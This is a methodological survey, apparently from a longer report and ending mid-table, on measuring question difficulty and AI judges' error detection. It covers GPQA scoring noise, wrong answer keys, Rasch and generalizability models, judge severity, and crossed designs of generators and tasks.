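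Noise on this scale makes real effects look smaller. Suppose non-experts have a 20% chance of correctly answering each question in one half of the set and a 50% chance for each question in the other half. The questions that none of the three people answered correctly then have an average true success rate of 26%, and those that one person answered correctly average 35%. A 33-point difference in scores therefore reflects only a 9-point difference in true rates. If difficulty does cause judging errors, a study that relies on these scores will find only about a quarter of the effect.

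Diamond's selection rule also causes range restriction. Nearly every Diamond question has the same expert score, and the non-expert score can only be 0 or 1 out of 3. In the example above, dropping the questions that two or three people answered correctly cuts the standard deviation of the scores from 30 points to 17. The researcher then needs roughly three times as many questions to estimate the slope relating judging errors to difficulty as precisely as before. The rule suits a benchmark that tests strong models on questions with agreed answers, but it removes the questions that non-experts find easy, which a study of judges also needs.

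### Hard questions and faulty ones

When a validator disagrees with a question's writer, the question may be hard or faulty. Even experts in the same subfield know different things, so GPQA's 35% disagreement rate is an upper limit on the share of faulty questions. That limit falls to 26% after excluding the mistakes validators admitted making.

Expert agreement doesn't prove that a question is sound. One GPQA question asks for the Kraus operators of a quantum state, but Kraus operators belong to quantum channels (operations on states). The question also has a wrong coefficient in a formula. The first validator admitted making a careless mistake, accepted the writer's answer and liked the question a lot. The second validator pointed out the bad wording, but only after the single round of revision had ended.

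*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) defines a bad item as one that systematically breaks the measurement logic of the test. The answer key may be wrong, or the question may depend on a skill the test isn't meant to measure, such as coping with an odd format. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, add ambiguous wording and bad grading to the list of causes. Bad grading takes the most work to find, because a reviewer has to read what the models wrote. About 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, are invalid. In one comparison, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from bottom to second place after these questions were corrected.

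Answer patterns can help reviewers find flawed questions. Models that do well on the rest of a test should be more likely to answer a sound question correctly, so Truong and colleagues flag questions where this correlation is unusually low or negative. Across nine benchmarks, experts found clear flaws in up to 84% of the flagged questions. Experts still need to check flagged questions because a sound question can show the same pattern if it requires a different ability from the others.

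Land and Bikel fit two curves to the answers that 114 models gave to each question. One curve assumes that a sufficiently able model will always give the answer in the key, and the other assumes that it never will. If the second fits better, abler models are less likely to give the key's answer. Among the 200 most suspect questions in seven benchmarks, 95% had wrong keys, excluding questions with no single right answer. GPT-5.4 judged which keys were wrong by combining the verdicts of several strong models, so this check is not independent of the test, because both depend on strong models disagreeing with the key.

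Response data alone can't show whether a flagged question has a wrong key. Weak models may answer almost at random while strong ones converge on a tempting wrong option, which produces the same curve as a wrong key. Land and Bikel therefore treat the flagged questions as a list for experts to review. A plain Rasch model would not flag these questions, because it has no term for questions on which the best solvers are consistently marked wrong. It gives a question with a wrong key a very high difficulty instead.

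Several of the seven benchmarks test AI judges, and on these a faulty label can be mistaken for an effect of difficulty. RM-Bench asks a judge to choose the better of two responses. The two-curve test flags 15% of its easy chat questions and 32% of its hard ones. In the hard questions, the response labeled better is deliberately terse, while the other is detailed but contains an inserted mistake. A judge could reasonably prefer the detailed response if the mistake is small, so some of the judges' extra errors on the hard questions are probably disagreements with a doubtful label.

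### The last few errors on Diamond

Wrong answer keys distort scores most when models make few real errors, as is now the case on Diamond. Artificial Analysis reported a score of 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in October 2026. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores have saturated. Its best result, as of September, was 95.45% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

A score of 96.3% leaves about seven wrong answers, which is far too few to estimate an error-detection rate. If the true rate is 70%, the standard error is 17 points. GPT-3.5, which scores 31% in Vals AI's table, gives about 137 wrong answers. A researcher could have the strong model answer every question many times, but most of its errors would still come from the same few questions.

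Some of these errors may be correct answers. Land and Bikel's test flagged 6 of the 165 Diamond questions they used. At that rate, about seven of the full 198 are suspect, as many as the strongest model gets wrong. The suspect questions and the ones that model gets wrong probably overlap a good deal, since the test flags questions on which more capable models' answers differ from the answer key.

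If three of a strong model's seven "errors" are correct answers to questions with wrong keys, a perfect judge would accept them and be scored as catching only 57% of the model's errors. On GPT-3.5's 137 wrong answers, the same three questions could lower the judge's score to 98% at worst. The resulting 41-point gap would look exactly like an effect of output sophistication. Experts should recheck the key of any question that strong generators get wrong before anyone counts the errors that judges missed.

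### Pass rates and fitted difficulty

GPQA cost about $120,000, mostly in payments to experts. Models can attempt a question hundreds of times for much less, which is why many researchers measure difficulty by a pass rate averaged over models. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues used a panel of 15 models, giving 960 attempts per problem, compared with five in GPQA.

Extra attempts by each model make the pass rate precise, but only for the panel of models tested. Adding stronger models to the panel raises the pass rate on every question. Repeated attempts by one model also share that model's strengths and gaps, so they can't make up for having too few models.

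A pass rate of zero is ambiguous in the same way as an expert's failure. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) addresses this with a system in which one model invents problems, another tries to solve them, and a separate verifier checks each problem together with its reference answer. The system can therefore keep a valid problem even if every attempt to solve it fails. This works well for indefinite integrals, because differentiating the answer should give back the original function. Valid problems that no sampled attempt solved made up 4.6% of the candidates in the first round of training and 8.7% in the third. A filter based on the solver's own successes would give no reason to keep them. But these problems all have a pass rate of zero, so only a stronger panel could rank them by difficulty.

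Fitting an item response model to the answers helps most when solvers have attempted different questions. Suppose two questions both have a pass rate of 60%, but a panel with ability 0 answered one and a panel with ability 2 answered the other. A Rasch fit gives them difficulties of about −0.4 and 1.6. When every solver attempts every question, the Rasch fit ranks the questions in the same order as their pass rates and only changes the spacing.

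Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, fitted a Rasch model to results from a public leaderboard, using between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each of six benchmarks. They then divided each benchmark's questions into ten groups by difficulty and tested models from the Qwen3 family, which were not used in the fit. Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group to the hardest. This is good evidence that the scale applies to new models, though mostly to those that resemble the old ones. Kordi and colleagues included every model evaluated on the leaderboard, and near-copies would add little independent information. Land and Bikel guarded against this by excluding models whose patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more with another model's.

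More elaborate statistical models can account for failures through parameters other than difficulty. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used answers from only 12 language models to estimate four properties of each of 41,871 questions, including a ceiling on how often even the best models succeed. The estimated difficulties rarely exceed 1.0, while DeepSeek-V3's estimated ability is above 3.0. If discrimination is around 1 and there is no ceiling, that gap implies a success rate of at least 88%. But DeepSeek V3 scores only 55% on GPQA Diamond, one of the benchmarks analysed, in Vals AI's table. The ceiling or discrimination estimates must therefore account for many of its failures. A researcher who wants difficulty to mean "likely to be failed" should convert such a statistical model's estimates into predicted failure rates for a named group of solvers.

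Zhou, Huang and colleagues report that their difficulty estimates are stable, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.95 between estimates fitted to part of the question pool and those fitted to all of it. The estimates therefore don't depend much on which other questions are in the pool, but another 12 models might not find the same questions hard.

### Completion time and estimated difficulty

Completion time can rank tasks by difficulty even when every solver eventually gets them right and failure rates are all zero. But it also depends on how much work a task involves and what people gain by persisting. GPQA's non-experts spent as long as they did partly because correct answers earned large bonuses.

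Average solution times can be misleading if they leave out unfinished attempts. If everyone solves task A in two hours, while half the people attempting task B solve it in one hour and the rest give up after four, the average time among those who succeed is shorter for B, even though B is harder. The analysis has to include the people who gave up and treat their times as "more than four hours".

Asking a language model is the cheapest way to estimate difficulty, but the estimate can be badly wrong. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, Tabib and Deedar (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o label 1,825 problems from the programming site LeetCode as easy, medium or hard. It matched the site's own labels 37.75% of the time and labeled 83% of the hard problems easy. A small statistical model trained on LeetCode's labels matched them 86% of the time. The comparison favors the small model, which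 also received each problem's acceptance rate (the share of submissions that pass) and its limits on input size. Tabib and Deedar removed this numerical information from GPT-4o's prompts. But GPT-4o was also inconsistent. After they told it to write 385 new hard problems, it labeled all but one of them medium.

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may do better. Models' ratings are also more informative after they attempt the task. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models attempt 38 kinds of task and then rate each attempt from 1 to 10 on several dimensions, including effort, ability and confidence. They measured how well each rating separated failures from successes, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The best rating, usually effort or ability, beat confidence by an average of 7 to 10 points. Choosing the best of several ratings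 after seeing the results exaggerates the gain somewhat. Effort predicted failure best on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence did best on recall tasks, so a rating of 7 may not mean the same difficulty in history as in algebra.

### How far human and model scales agree

Kordi and colleagues compared their fitted difficulties with common measures of question difficulty. The table gives some of the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

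| Benchmark | Human-based measure | Correlation with fitted difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | Answer length | 0.56 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | Number of reasoning steps | 0.49 |
| MATH | Number of reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | Answer length | −0.13 |
| GPQA, extended set | Answer length | −0.17 |
| MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | Answer length | −0.28 |

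The first two figures are the highest in the comparison. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the measures include school grade and experts' ratings of each question as easy, medium or hard. All of them correlate positively but weakly with fitted difficulty. Kordi and colleagues conclude that what makes a task hard for language models differs from what people consider hard.

The evidence supports a narrower conclusion because answer length and school grade are stand-ins for human difficulty and don't measure how often people fail a question. Humans and models could fail the same questions even if both scales disagreed with answer length. The correlations also come from within single benchmarks, where range restriction weakens them. A comparison ranging from school arithmetic to research mathematics would surely show more agreement.

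The choice of models can also change how well model and human difficulty scales match. Kordi and colleagues describe earlier work by Ding and colleagues, who searched for a subset of language models whose difficulty ranking best matched human judgements. Such a panel may be useful, but because it was chosen to agree with people, its agreement is not evidence that models and people generally find the same things hard.

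Because of this disagreement, a study of judges should choose a solver group that suits its research question. If the judges are human experts, the failure rates of human experts are the natural measure of difficulty, and a panel of models may be a poor substitute. A model-based scale is more relevant for AI judges, but the study must guard against a kind of circularity.

### Keeping generators and judges out of the difficulty scale

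The most convenient solvers are the generators in the study, since their answers are already on file. But using them to measure difficulty can create an apparent effect of difficulty where none exists. Suppose all the tasks are equally hard, and a weak generator fails each one with probability 60% and a strong generator with probability 20%, independently. The researcher scores each task's difficulty as the share of the two generators that failed it. The tasks that the weak generator fails then have an average difficulty score of 0.6, while those that the strong generator fails average 0.8.

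Suppose the judges catch 88% of the weak generator's errors and 73% of the strong one's, whatever the task. They will then catch 86% of errors on tasks that only one generator failed and 81% on tasks that both failed. This difference comes entirely from the generators, though it looks like an effect of difficulty, because the strong generator contributes a seventh of the errors on tasks that only one failed and half of those on tasks that both failed.

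Adding a term for the generator to the analysis removes this illusion, but another bias can remain. Suppose the strong generator repeatedly makes the same mistake on one task and explains its wrong answer convincingly each time. Those failures raise the task's difficulty score. The analysis may then attribute the judges' failure to catch the errors to the task's difficulty, when it comes from this particular combination of task and generator.

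A separate panel of solvers avoids both problems. Its members should not be judges in the study or have written any of the outputs. AI judges often solve the problem themselves before giving a verdict, so if they were on the panel, their solving mistakes would raise the measured difficulty that is supposed to explain their judging mistakes. Ideally the panel contains weak and strong solvers from several developers, so that few tasks have a pass rate of exactly 0% or 100%. Testing the finished scale on other models, as Kordi and colleagues did, shows whether it depends too heavily on the panel.

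An easier fix is to score each output's task by how often the *other* generators failed it. This only works with a fitted model that allows for those generators' different abilities, because a plain average is misleading here too. In the example with two generators, a plain average would give the strong one's errors a difficulty of 60% and the weak one's 20%, though the tasks are equally hard.

### From hard to solve to hard to judge

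Even a sound scale of how hard problems are to solve may not predict errors in judging solutions. The self-grading scores of Pandit and colleagues can't show whether it does. A model that accepts every step would seem to grade worse on the problems it solves badly, because more of its steps there are wrong, even though it accepts correct steps and detects errors at the same rates on every problem.

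In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues sorted problems into four equal groups by difficulty and measured the two rates separately. As the problems got harder, AI judges accepted fewer correct answers, but their error detection showed no consistent change. In signal detection terms, the judges became worse at telling correct from incorrect answers (a lower *d′*) and also stricter, and the effects of these two changes on error detection roughly cancelled out.

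This pattern makes sense if judges compare each output with an answer of their own. Suppose a judge solves the problem with probability *s* and accepts an output only if it matches that answer. The correct-acceptance rate is then *s*. The judge misses an error only when its own answer is also wrong and happens to be the same wrong answer. If two wrong answers match with probability *m*, then

error-detection rate = 1 − (1 − *s*) × *m*.

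Between an easy problem with *s* = 90% and a hard one with *s* = 40%, correct acceptance falls by 50 points. The fall in error detection depends on *m*:

| Chance that two wrong answers match (*m*) | Errors caught, easy problem | Errors caught, hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 94% |
| 33% | 97% | 80% |
| 50% | 95% | 70% |

The top row may approximate a problem with many possible wrong answers. The middle row applies to a four-option question like those in GPQA, if wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options. The bottom row could describe a problem with a tempting trap, or a judge and a generator that learned the same misconception from similar training data. The same judges could therefore miss many more errors on hard questions than on easy ones in a multiple-choice study, but hardly any more in an open-answer study.

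## What rating models of AI judges have and have not separated

Many studies of AI judges use scores instead of right-or-wrong verdicts. For example, a judge rates a summary from 1 to 5, and researchers compare its scores with those of people or other models. In 2026 several groups fitted psychometric models to such scores. Some separate the effects of judges from those of scoring criteria, and a few also separate the effects of tasks from those of generators. But a high score can mean that the work is good or that the judge missed its faults, and separating these effects doesn't show which is true.

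### Summaries with a single quality term

SummEval is a public dataset of 1,600 summaries that 16 systems produced from the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Cong and colleagues had 17 open-weight language models rate the same summaries. The largest model has 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

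One many-facet Rasch model was fitted to the human ratings and another to the AI ratings. Each model has terms for the quality of the summary, the severity of the rater, the severity of the criterion and the steps of the rating scale. The two models' estimates of summary quality correlated at 0.37.

Cong and colleagues then asked whether the same cases are hard for people and AI judges. Their measure, residual hardness, is the average distance between the ratings a summary received on one criterion and the ratings the model predicts. If the model predicts 4.2, 3.8 and 4.0 for three raters who give 4, 2 and 5, the distances are 0.2, 1.8 and 1.0, and the residual hardness is their average, 1.0. Over the 6,400 combinations of summary and criterion, human and AI hardness correlated at only 0.145. Keeping only the experts and the seven largest AI judges raised the rank correlation for quality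 to 0.69, but the rank correlation for hardness was still only 0.09.

The mismatch between AI judges and people depended on the criterion. If a case counts as hard when its difficulty is above its group's median, 75% of the consistency ratings were hard for the AI judges and 51% were hard for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. Cong and colleagues suggest that checking a summary's claims against the article is especially hard for AI judges.

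Noise probably accounts for some of the low correlation between human and AI hardness scores, since each human score is an average of only eight distances. Correcting the quality correlation for measurement error raises it from 0.37 to 0.41. If the human and AI hardness scores had reliabilities of 0.25 and 0.5, even a true correlation of 0.41 between them would appear as 0.145.

A bigger problem with using residual hardness to study missed errors is that an error every judge missed can look easier to judge than one every judge caught. If a fluent, well-organised summary contains one false statement and all the judges catch it, they might give the summary 2 for consistency and 5 for everything else. The model has one quality term for the whole summary, so it predicts about 4 on every criterion, and the distance between the consistency rating and the prediction is 2. If all the judges miss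 the false statement, they give 5 throughout and the distances are close to zero. Cong and colleagues warn against reading residual hardness as the difficulty of an item.

The single quality term also combines the effects of the article and the system that summarised it. The published model doesn't separate them, though the data would allow it because every system summarised every article. A researcher could replace the 1,600 quality terms with a term for each article, a term for each system and an interaction for each pairing. The interaction would include the quirks of the one summary each system wrote of each article.

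Cong and colleagues compare extractive systems, which copy sentences from the article, with abstractive systems, which write new ones. Among the extractive cases, 52% were hard for AI judges and 39% were hard for people. Among the abstractive cases, the figures were 49% and 54%. The articles were the same for both types, so differences between articles can't explain this contrast.

### Prompt wordings as exam questions

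Choi and colleagues use a graded response model, which extends the two-parameter model to ordered scores. Their test items are four wordings of a judge's instructions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. Each wording has its own discrimination and score thresholds, but each piece of work has a single quality value across all four wordings.

They apply two checks to each of seven judges before comparing it with people. The first is that the variance in estimated quality among works that received the same score must be similar under all four wordings (a coefficient of variation below 0.1). The second is that reliability, the share of variation in the quality estimates that is not estimation error, must be above 0.7.

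This design isolates the effect of wording on a judge, but a judge that misses the same mistakes under every wording can easily pass the first check. The quality value includes the effects of both task and generator, so the model can't be used to tell whether either affects judging.

The second check depends partly on which works the judge scored. If the estimation error has a variance of 0.25 and the quality estimates have a variance of 1, reliability is 1/1.25, or 0.8, and the judge passes. If the works are more alike and the quality estimates have a variance of only 0.25, reliability drops to 0.5 and the same judge fails. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, makes this objection to Choi and colleagues, who read a low reliability as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge.

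The objection matters for comparisons between weak and strong generators. If a strong generator's answers are all fairly good, they vary less in quality, so a judge will have lower reliability on them even if it judges them just as well.

### Severity among AI judges

These models estimate severity more convincingly than any other facet. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, registered hypotheses and analyses before collecting the main data. Twelve AI judges each scored 977 practice essays three times. The essays were for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which uses a scale of 0 to 1,000. The judges' average scores spanned 219 points, from 30 above the human scores for the most lenient, Llama 3.3 70B, to 189 below for the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

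Correlations with the human scores did not reveal the judges' differences in severity, because subtracting 200 points from every essay's score leaves a correlation unchanged. The correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 judges. On a set of English essays scored by two trained human raters, the raters differed in average severity by about 1% of the scale, while the AI judges spanned 15% to 33%. A range over 11 judges will naturally exceed the gap between two people, but the standard deviation of AI severity was still 8 to 15 times the human one.

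A severe AI judge can fail essays that human scores would pass. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite did this to 56% of all essays. Correcting its average score using 100 human-scored essays reduced that figure to 10%, but the judge then passed 16% of essays that the human scores would have failed. About a quarter of its decisions still disagreed with the human scores, so severity explained only part of the disagreement. The human scores are also an imperfect standard because they come from online correction services and each essay has only one score.

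A single severity value per judge may also be too simple. The AI judges scored the weakest fifth of the ENEM essays 62 points above the human scores on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Errors in the human scores would produce some of this pattern, because essays with unusually high human scores have often been scored too high. Sunkavalli therefore repeated the analysis on the English essays, sorting them by one human rater's scores and comparing the AI scores with the other rater's. The pattern held on two of the four essay sets, disappeared on one and reversed on another. If strong generators write better work, a judge that compresses the scale in this way could seem biased against them.

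Versions of the same judge can also differ considerably in severity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the ENEM essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did. A laboratory that updates its judge whenever it tests a new generator would confound the change of judge with the change of generator.

Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, use one statistical model to separate the effects of the generator, the task and the judge on scores. GIM is a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems from Meta. The statistical model predicts a score from the generator's ability and the problem's difficulty and discrimination, plus one constant for the judge's leniency. They fitted it to data from 53 model configurations and five AI judges. The judges' average scores differed by up to 8.2 percentage points.

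The constant assumes that each judge is equally lenient on every problem and towards every generator. Suppose the generators solve a hard problem 20% of the time, and all five judges accept every correct answer and 40% of the wrong ones. The average score is then 52%, so the model rates the problem as moderately difficult. GIM's judges have a reference answer or a detailed marking scheme, which probably makes them much less likely to accept wrong answers than judges working unaided.

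### Dividing the variance of a score

Generalizability theory, another tool from educational measurement, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each facet and from each combination of facets. Suppose 40 systems answer the same tasks and the same judges score all the answers. System variance means that the systems' average scores differ by more than chance would produce. System-by-task variance means that the differences between systems change from task to task, and system-by-judge variance means that they change from judge to judge.

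Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated these components from about 350,000 scores on a 0-to-5 scale. In most of the study, 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each) answered the same tasks, and nine AI judges scored every answer three times. The repeats separate the three-way interaction between system, task and judge from random variation between runs. The service that ran the models returned stored copies for 99.8% of the first repeats, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent if this had gone unnoticed.

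The share of variance due to the system was 4.1% on tasks from AlpacaEval 2, 4.5% on MT-Bench and 19.2% on Arena-Hard, which are three widely used chatbot benchmarks. On a fourth set, for which Anand had picked tasks that separate systems well, it was 16.6%. Anand's published figures for MT-Bench imply roughly the following division:

| Source of variation in MT-Bench scores | Share |
|---|---|
| System | 4.5% |
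| System by task | 29% |
| System by judge | 3% |
| System by task by judge | 27% |
| Tasks, judges, task by judge, and repeats | 36% |

A share of 4.5% doesn't make the benchmark useless, because averaging over many tasks shrinks the system-by-task variation. With only one judge, however, no number of tasks shrinks the system-by-judge variation. As the number of tasks grows, the reliability of a comparison between systems therefore approaches

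system variance / (system variance + system-by-judge variance).

On MT-Bench this limit is 0.60, or 0.80 with only the panel's six current models as judges. It rises to 0.99 in a smaller experiment where judges chose the better of two answers instead of giving scores. That method has its own bias, as a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

Anand's design crosses tasks with generators, as a study must to separate item difficulty from output sophistication, but its outcome is still the judges' score. The 29% for system by task includes both cases where a system really did badly on a task and cases where all the judges misread its answer, and the two cannot be distinguished from the scores.

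In Sunkavalli's essay audit, 56.7% of the variance lay between essays on the same topic, 16.7% between judges, 14.3% in judge-by-essay combinations and 7.8% between repeats. The topic accounted for 3.5% and judge-by-topic combinations for 1.0%. The judges' severity therefore hardly depended on the topic, but the eight topics came from one exam and differed little in difficulty. The analysis has no term for the writer, so it cannot separate a student's skill from the quality of one essay.

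*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) adds repeated answers from the same generator. Five models answered each of MT-Bench's 80 questions ten times, and the same five models rated every answer from 1 to 10. The variance between a model's attempts at the same question was 0.27 for Qwen 2.5 7B, the lowest-rated model, and about zero for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The variance between questions was also lower for those two models, at about 0.4 compared with 1.53 for Qwen. This narrowing would lower a judge's reliability on strong generators.

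Zhu and colleagues conclude that stronger models give more consistent answers, but the judges may be unable to see the differences. Gemini gave its own answers an average of 9.88 out of 10, which leaves almost no room for a better attempt to score higher.

The judges also disagreed about how much the generators differ in quality. Claude rated Gemini's answers 2.7 points above Qwen's on average, while Qwen rated the two equally. Qwen may have missed faults that Claude noticed, or Claude may have rewarded a style that Qwen ignored. The first explanation is more plausible because Qwen is a much weaker model, but the scores don't rule out the second.

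### Consistency and accuracy

Many of these studies report reliability, which measures how consistently a procedure ranks the things it measures. Zhu tests whether high reliability is a sign of a good judge, using 210 short science answers, each with a checklist of ten points it might contain. Zhu put the points into the answers, so the correct verdict on each was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which points were present and gave usable verdicts on 180 answers.

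The Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, is a common reliability measure for such data. It is high when answers that satisfy one point on the checklist tend to satisfy the others too. Claude was wrong on 4.7% of the points, but KR-20 was almost the same for its verdicts (0.5223) as for the correct ones (0.5231).

The coefficient mostly reflected how widely the answers varied in quality. In simulations with Claude's error rate held fixed, Zhu moved it from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only that variation. A judge with a 10% error rate and one with a 20% error rate got almost the same coefficient, 0.45 and 0.46, when the second judged a more varied set of answers.

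Systematic mistakes can raise KR-20 because it counts a repeated mistake as consistency. If Claude's errors had been independent, they would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47, but they were concentrated in certain answers and questions (3 of the 13 questions accounted for 46 of the 85 errors).

Claude's rates of correct verdicts, which KR-20 does not include, are more useful. Claude accepted 99.9% of the points that were present (the correct-acceptance rate) and rejected 89.6% of those that were absent (the error-detection rate), so nearly all its errors were lenient.

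Adding judges or repeats has the same limitation. On SummEval, Anand found that going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but raised the rank correlation with the experts' ordering of the systems only from 0.60 to 0.71. In Sunkavalli's audit, one or two calls were enough for a stable score, but on three of the four sets of English essays, even the most accurate AI judge differed from the human scores more than the two human raters differed from each other.

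Close agreement with people is better evidence, but it can still mislead. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that, for most agreement measures on rating scales, the risk of a false positive peaked when agreement was in the range conventionally called "almost perfect" and returned to its nominal level only when agreement exceeded 0.99. This is probably because even a small bias looks statistically significant when a judge has little random error.

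Agreement among judges means less if they make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this with pairs of responses for which they had trusted labels. Ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, had errors that correlated at 0.21 on average. In an average of *n* judges, a correlation of *r* leaves as much independent information as

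*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent judges would give, which here is about 3.5. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they were worth about 1.4 judges.

The cases that fool several strong judges together are not just the ones that weaker judges find hard. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how often the small models failed on each pair, the average correlation between leading models' errors barely changed (0.465 before and 0.467 after).

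### Why known verdicts are needed

Judges that miss a strong generator's errors will overrate it. If the whole panel misses them, adding tasks, repeats or judges of the same kind makes the estimate more precise without making it more accurate. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that in their model, any bias the whole panel shares becomes part of the generator's score.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, analyze AI judges' decisions without labels. Their model estimates which of two answers a panel of judges prefers. They state explicitly that this is the panel's consensus, not the correct choice. The model also calculates a risk score for each decision from the judges' uncertainty, their disagreements and their sensitivity to changes in the prompt.

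Ba and colleagues then compared the panels' majority votes with the labels. The votes were wrong on 19% to 37% of items, depending on the benchmark. Decisions in the half with the lowest risk scores were wrong less often, but still 6% of the time on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and 24% of the time on LLMBar, a test of whether judges notice which answer follows the instructions. Without labels, a user could use the score to find safer decisions but couldn't tell how often those decisions were wrong.

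When the correct labels are known, a Rasch model can describe judging errors directly. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 open-weight models grade students' science answers with labels such as correct, partly correct and contradictory. Experts had already labelled the answers, so each AI label could be marked right or wrong. In this Rasch model, ability means skill at grading, and difficulty means how likely graders are to mislabel an answer. Difficulty estimates from two separate halves of the graders correlated at about 0.79. Answers further in meaning from the reference answer were harder to grade, and the graders used "partly correct" more often on hard answers.

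Even this model gives each student answer only one difficulty value, which combines the effects of the question, the student and that particular answer. It also has a term for each grader on each question, but those terms average zero across graders, so they show only which graders did relatively well on that question. If a question confuses every grader, all the answers to it look hard. Separating the question's effect from the student's would require several answers from the same student, with each student identified.

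Anand's MT-Bench data do not record which answers were correct. They contain 42 systems' answers to 42 tasks, 1,764 in all, and 47,628 scores from nine judges. If somebody added this information, the scores would show how highly each judge rated wrong answers for every combination of task and system. This would work best for the mathematics, reasoning and coding questions, because many of the others have no single right answer.

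## Crossing tasks with generators of different strength

Problems with known answers allow comparisons that Anand's chatbot scores do not. If several generators attempt the same problems and the same judges assess all the attempts, a researcher can compare error detection between generators on one task, and between tasks for one generator. *Variation in Verification* by Zhou and colleagues is a large example of this crossed design.

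### Fifteen models as generators and judges

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and 14 open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Every model served as both generator and judge. The 4,444 problems came from 12 benchmarks and covered mathematics (2,347 problems, from school arithmetic to olympiads), college-level knowledge (1,196) and reasoning about short texts (901).

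The researchers measured a model's strength as a generator by its overall pass rate, and a problem's difficulty by the panel's pass rate on it. From each model's 64 attempts at a problem, they drew eight answers for judging, four right and four wrong wherever the model had produced enough of each. Each judge saw the problem and the full solution but no reference answer, and reasoned in writing before giving its verdict. The 15 judges gave about eight million verdicts.

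Task difficulty affected correct acceptance but had no consistent effect on error detection. As generators got stronger, error detection fell steeply, while correct acceptance rose only slightly. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B detected 68% of the errors by Llama-3.1-8B and 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The same pattern appeared in all three subject areas and for nearly every judge.

One problem shows how a judge's own faulty solution can make it reject a correct answer. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers. The bags end up with the same contents if Bob picks either of the two balls that now share a colour, so the probability is 2/6. A small Qwen model answered correctly. GPT-4o, as the judge, counted only one particular ball as correct, calculated a probability of 1/5 and rejected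 the answer.

To see how common this was, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini look for such solving mistakes in GPT-4o's written judgments of 5,000 correct answers at each difficulty level. The share of wrongful rejections containing these mistakes grew as problems got harder. That growth is better evidence than the mistakes themselves, because a judge that rejects a correct answer has usually made a mistake somewhere.

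The proposed explanation for the effect of generator strength is that weak generators make errors that are easier to spot. Llama-3.1-8B was asked for the probability that two numbers drawn from the first six primes have an even sum. It noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted those cases as even and concluded that the probability was 1. A strong generator is more likely to overlook a case early on and reason consistently from there. GPT-4.1-mini checked 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic arithmetic or factual mistakes, and missing final answers, and these surface errors were rarer in the work of stronger generators.

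But the two trends could run in parallel for other reasons. If judges rely on surface errors, they should catch a larger share of one generator's flawed answers when those answers contain surface errors than when they don't. The gap between generators should also shrink if a researcher compares only answers without surface errors. Zhou and colleagues have the data for both checks but report only a decline across generators.

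The evidence for that decline comes from 15 generators built by five developers, so the sample size is 15 generators, however many verdicts were collected. These generators also differ in many ways besides their pass rates. Comparing models within a family, such as Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, holds style and training methods more nearly constant.

### When generators fail on different tasks

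Even if every generator answers every task, their errors may not be comparable, because error detection counts only wrong answers and generators get different tasks wrong.

Suppose a judge catches 90% of errors on easy tasks and 50% on hard ones, regardless of which generator made them, and there are 100 tasks of each kind. A weak generator fails 60 easy tasks and 90 hard ones, so the judge catches on average 54 + 45 = 99 of its 150 errors, or 66%. A strong generator fails 5 easy tasks and 60 hard ones, so the judge catches on average 4.5 + 30 = 34.5 of its 65 errors, or 53%. The judge catches both generators' errors at the same rate on tasks of equal difficulty, so the 13-point gap is entirely a composition effect, caused by the strong generator's errors being more concentrated on hard tasks.

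To reduce this effect, Zhou and colleagues draw four right and four wrong answers per problem, which stops a generator's most frequent failures from dominating its error pool. When comparing generators, they also keep only the problems that every generator got wrong at least once in 64 attempts, and use one wrong answer per problem from each generator. They repeat the random choice eight times and average the results.

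Applied to the invented example, with each generator attempting every task 64 times, the two steps do the following:

| Wrong answers included | Weak generator's errors caught | Strong generator's errors caught |
|---|---|---|
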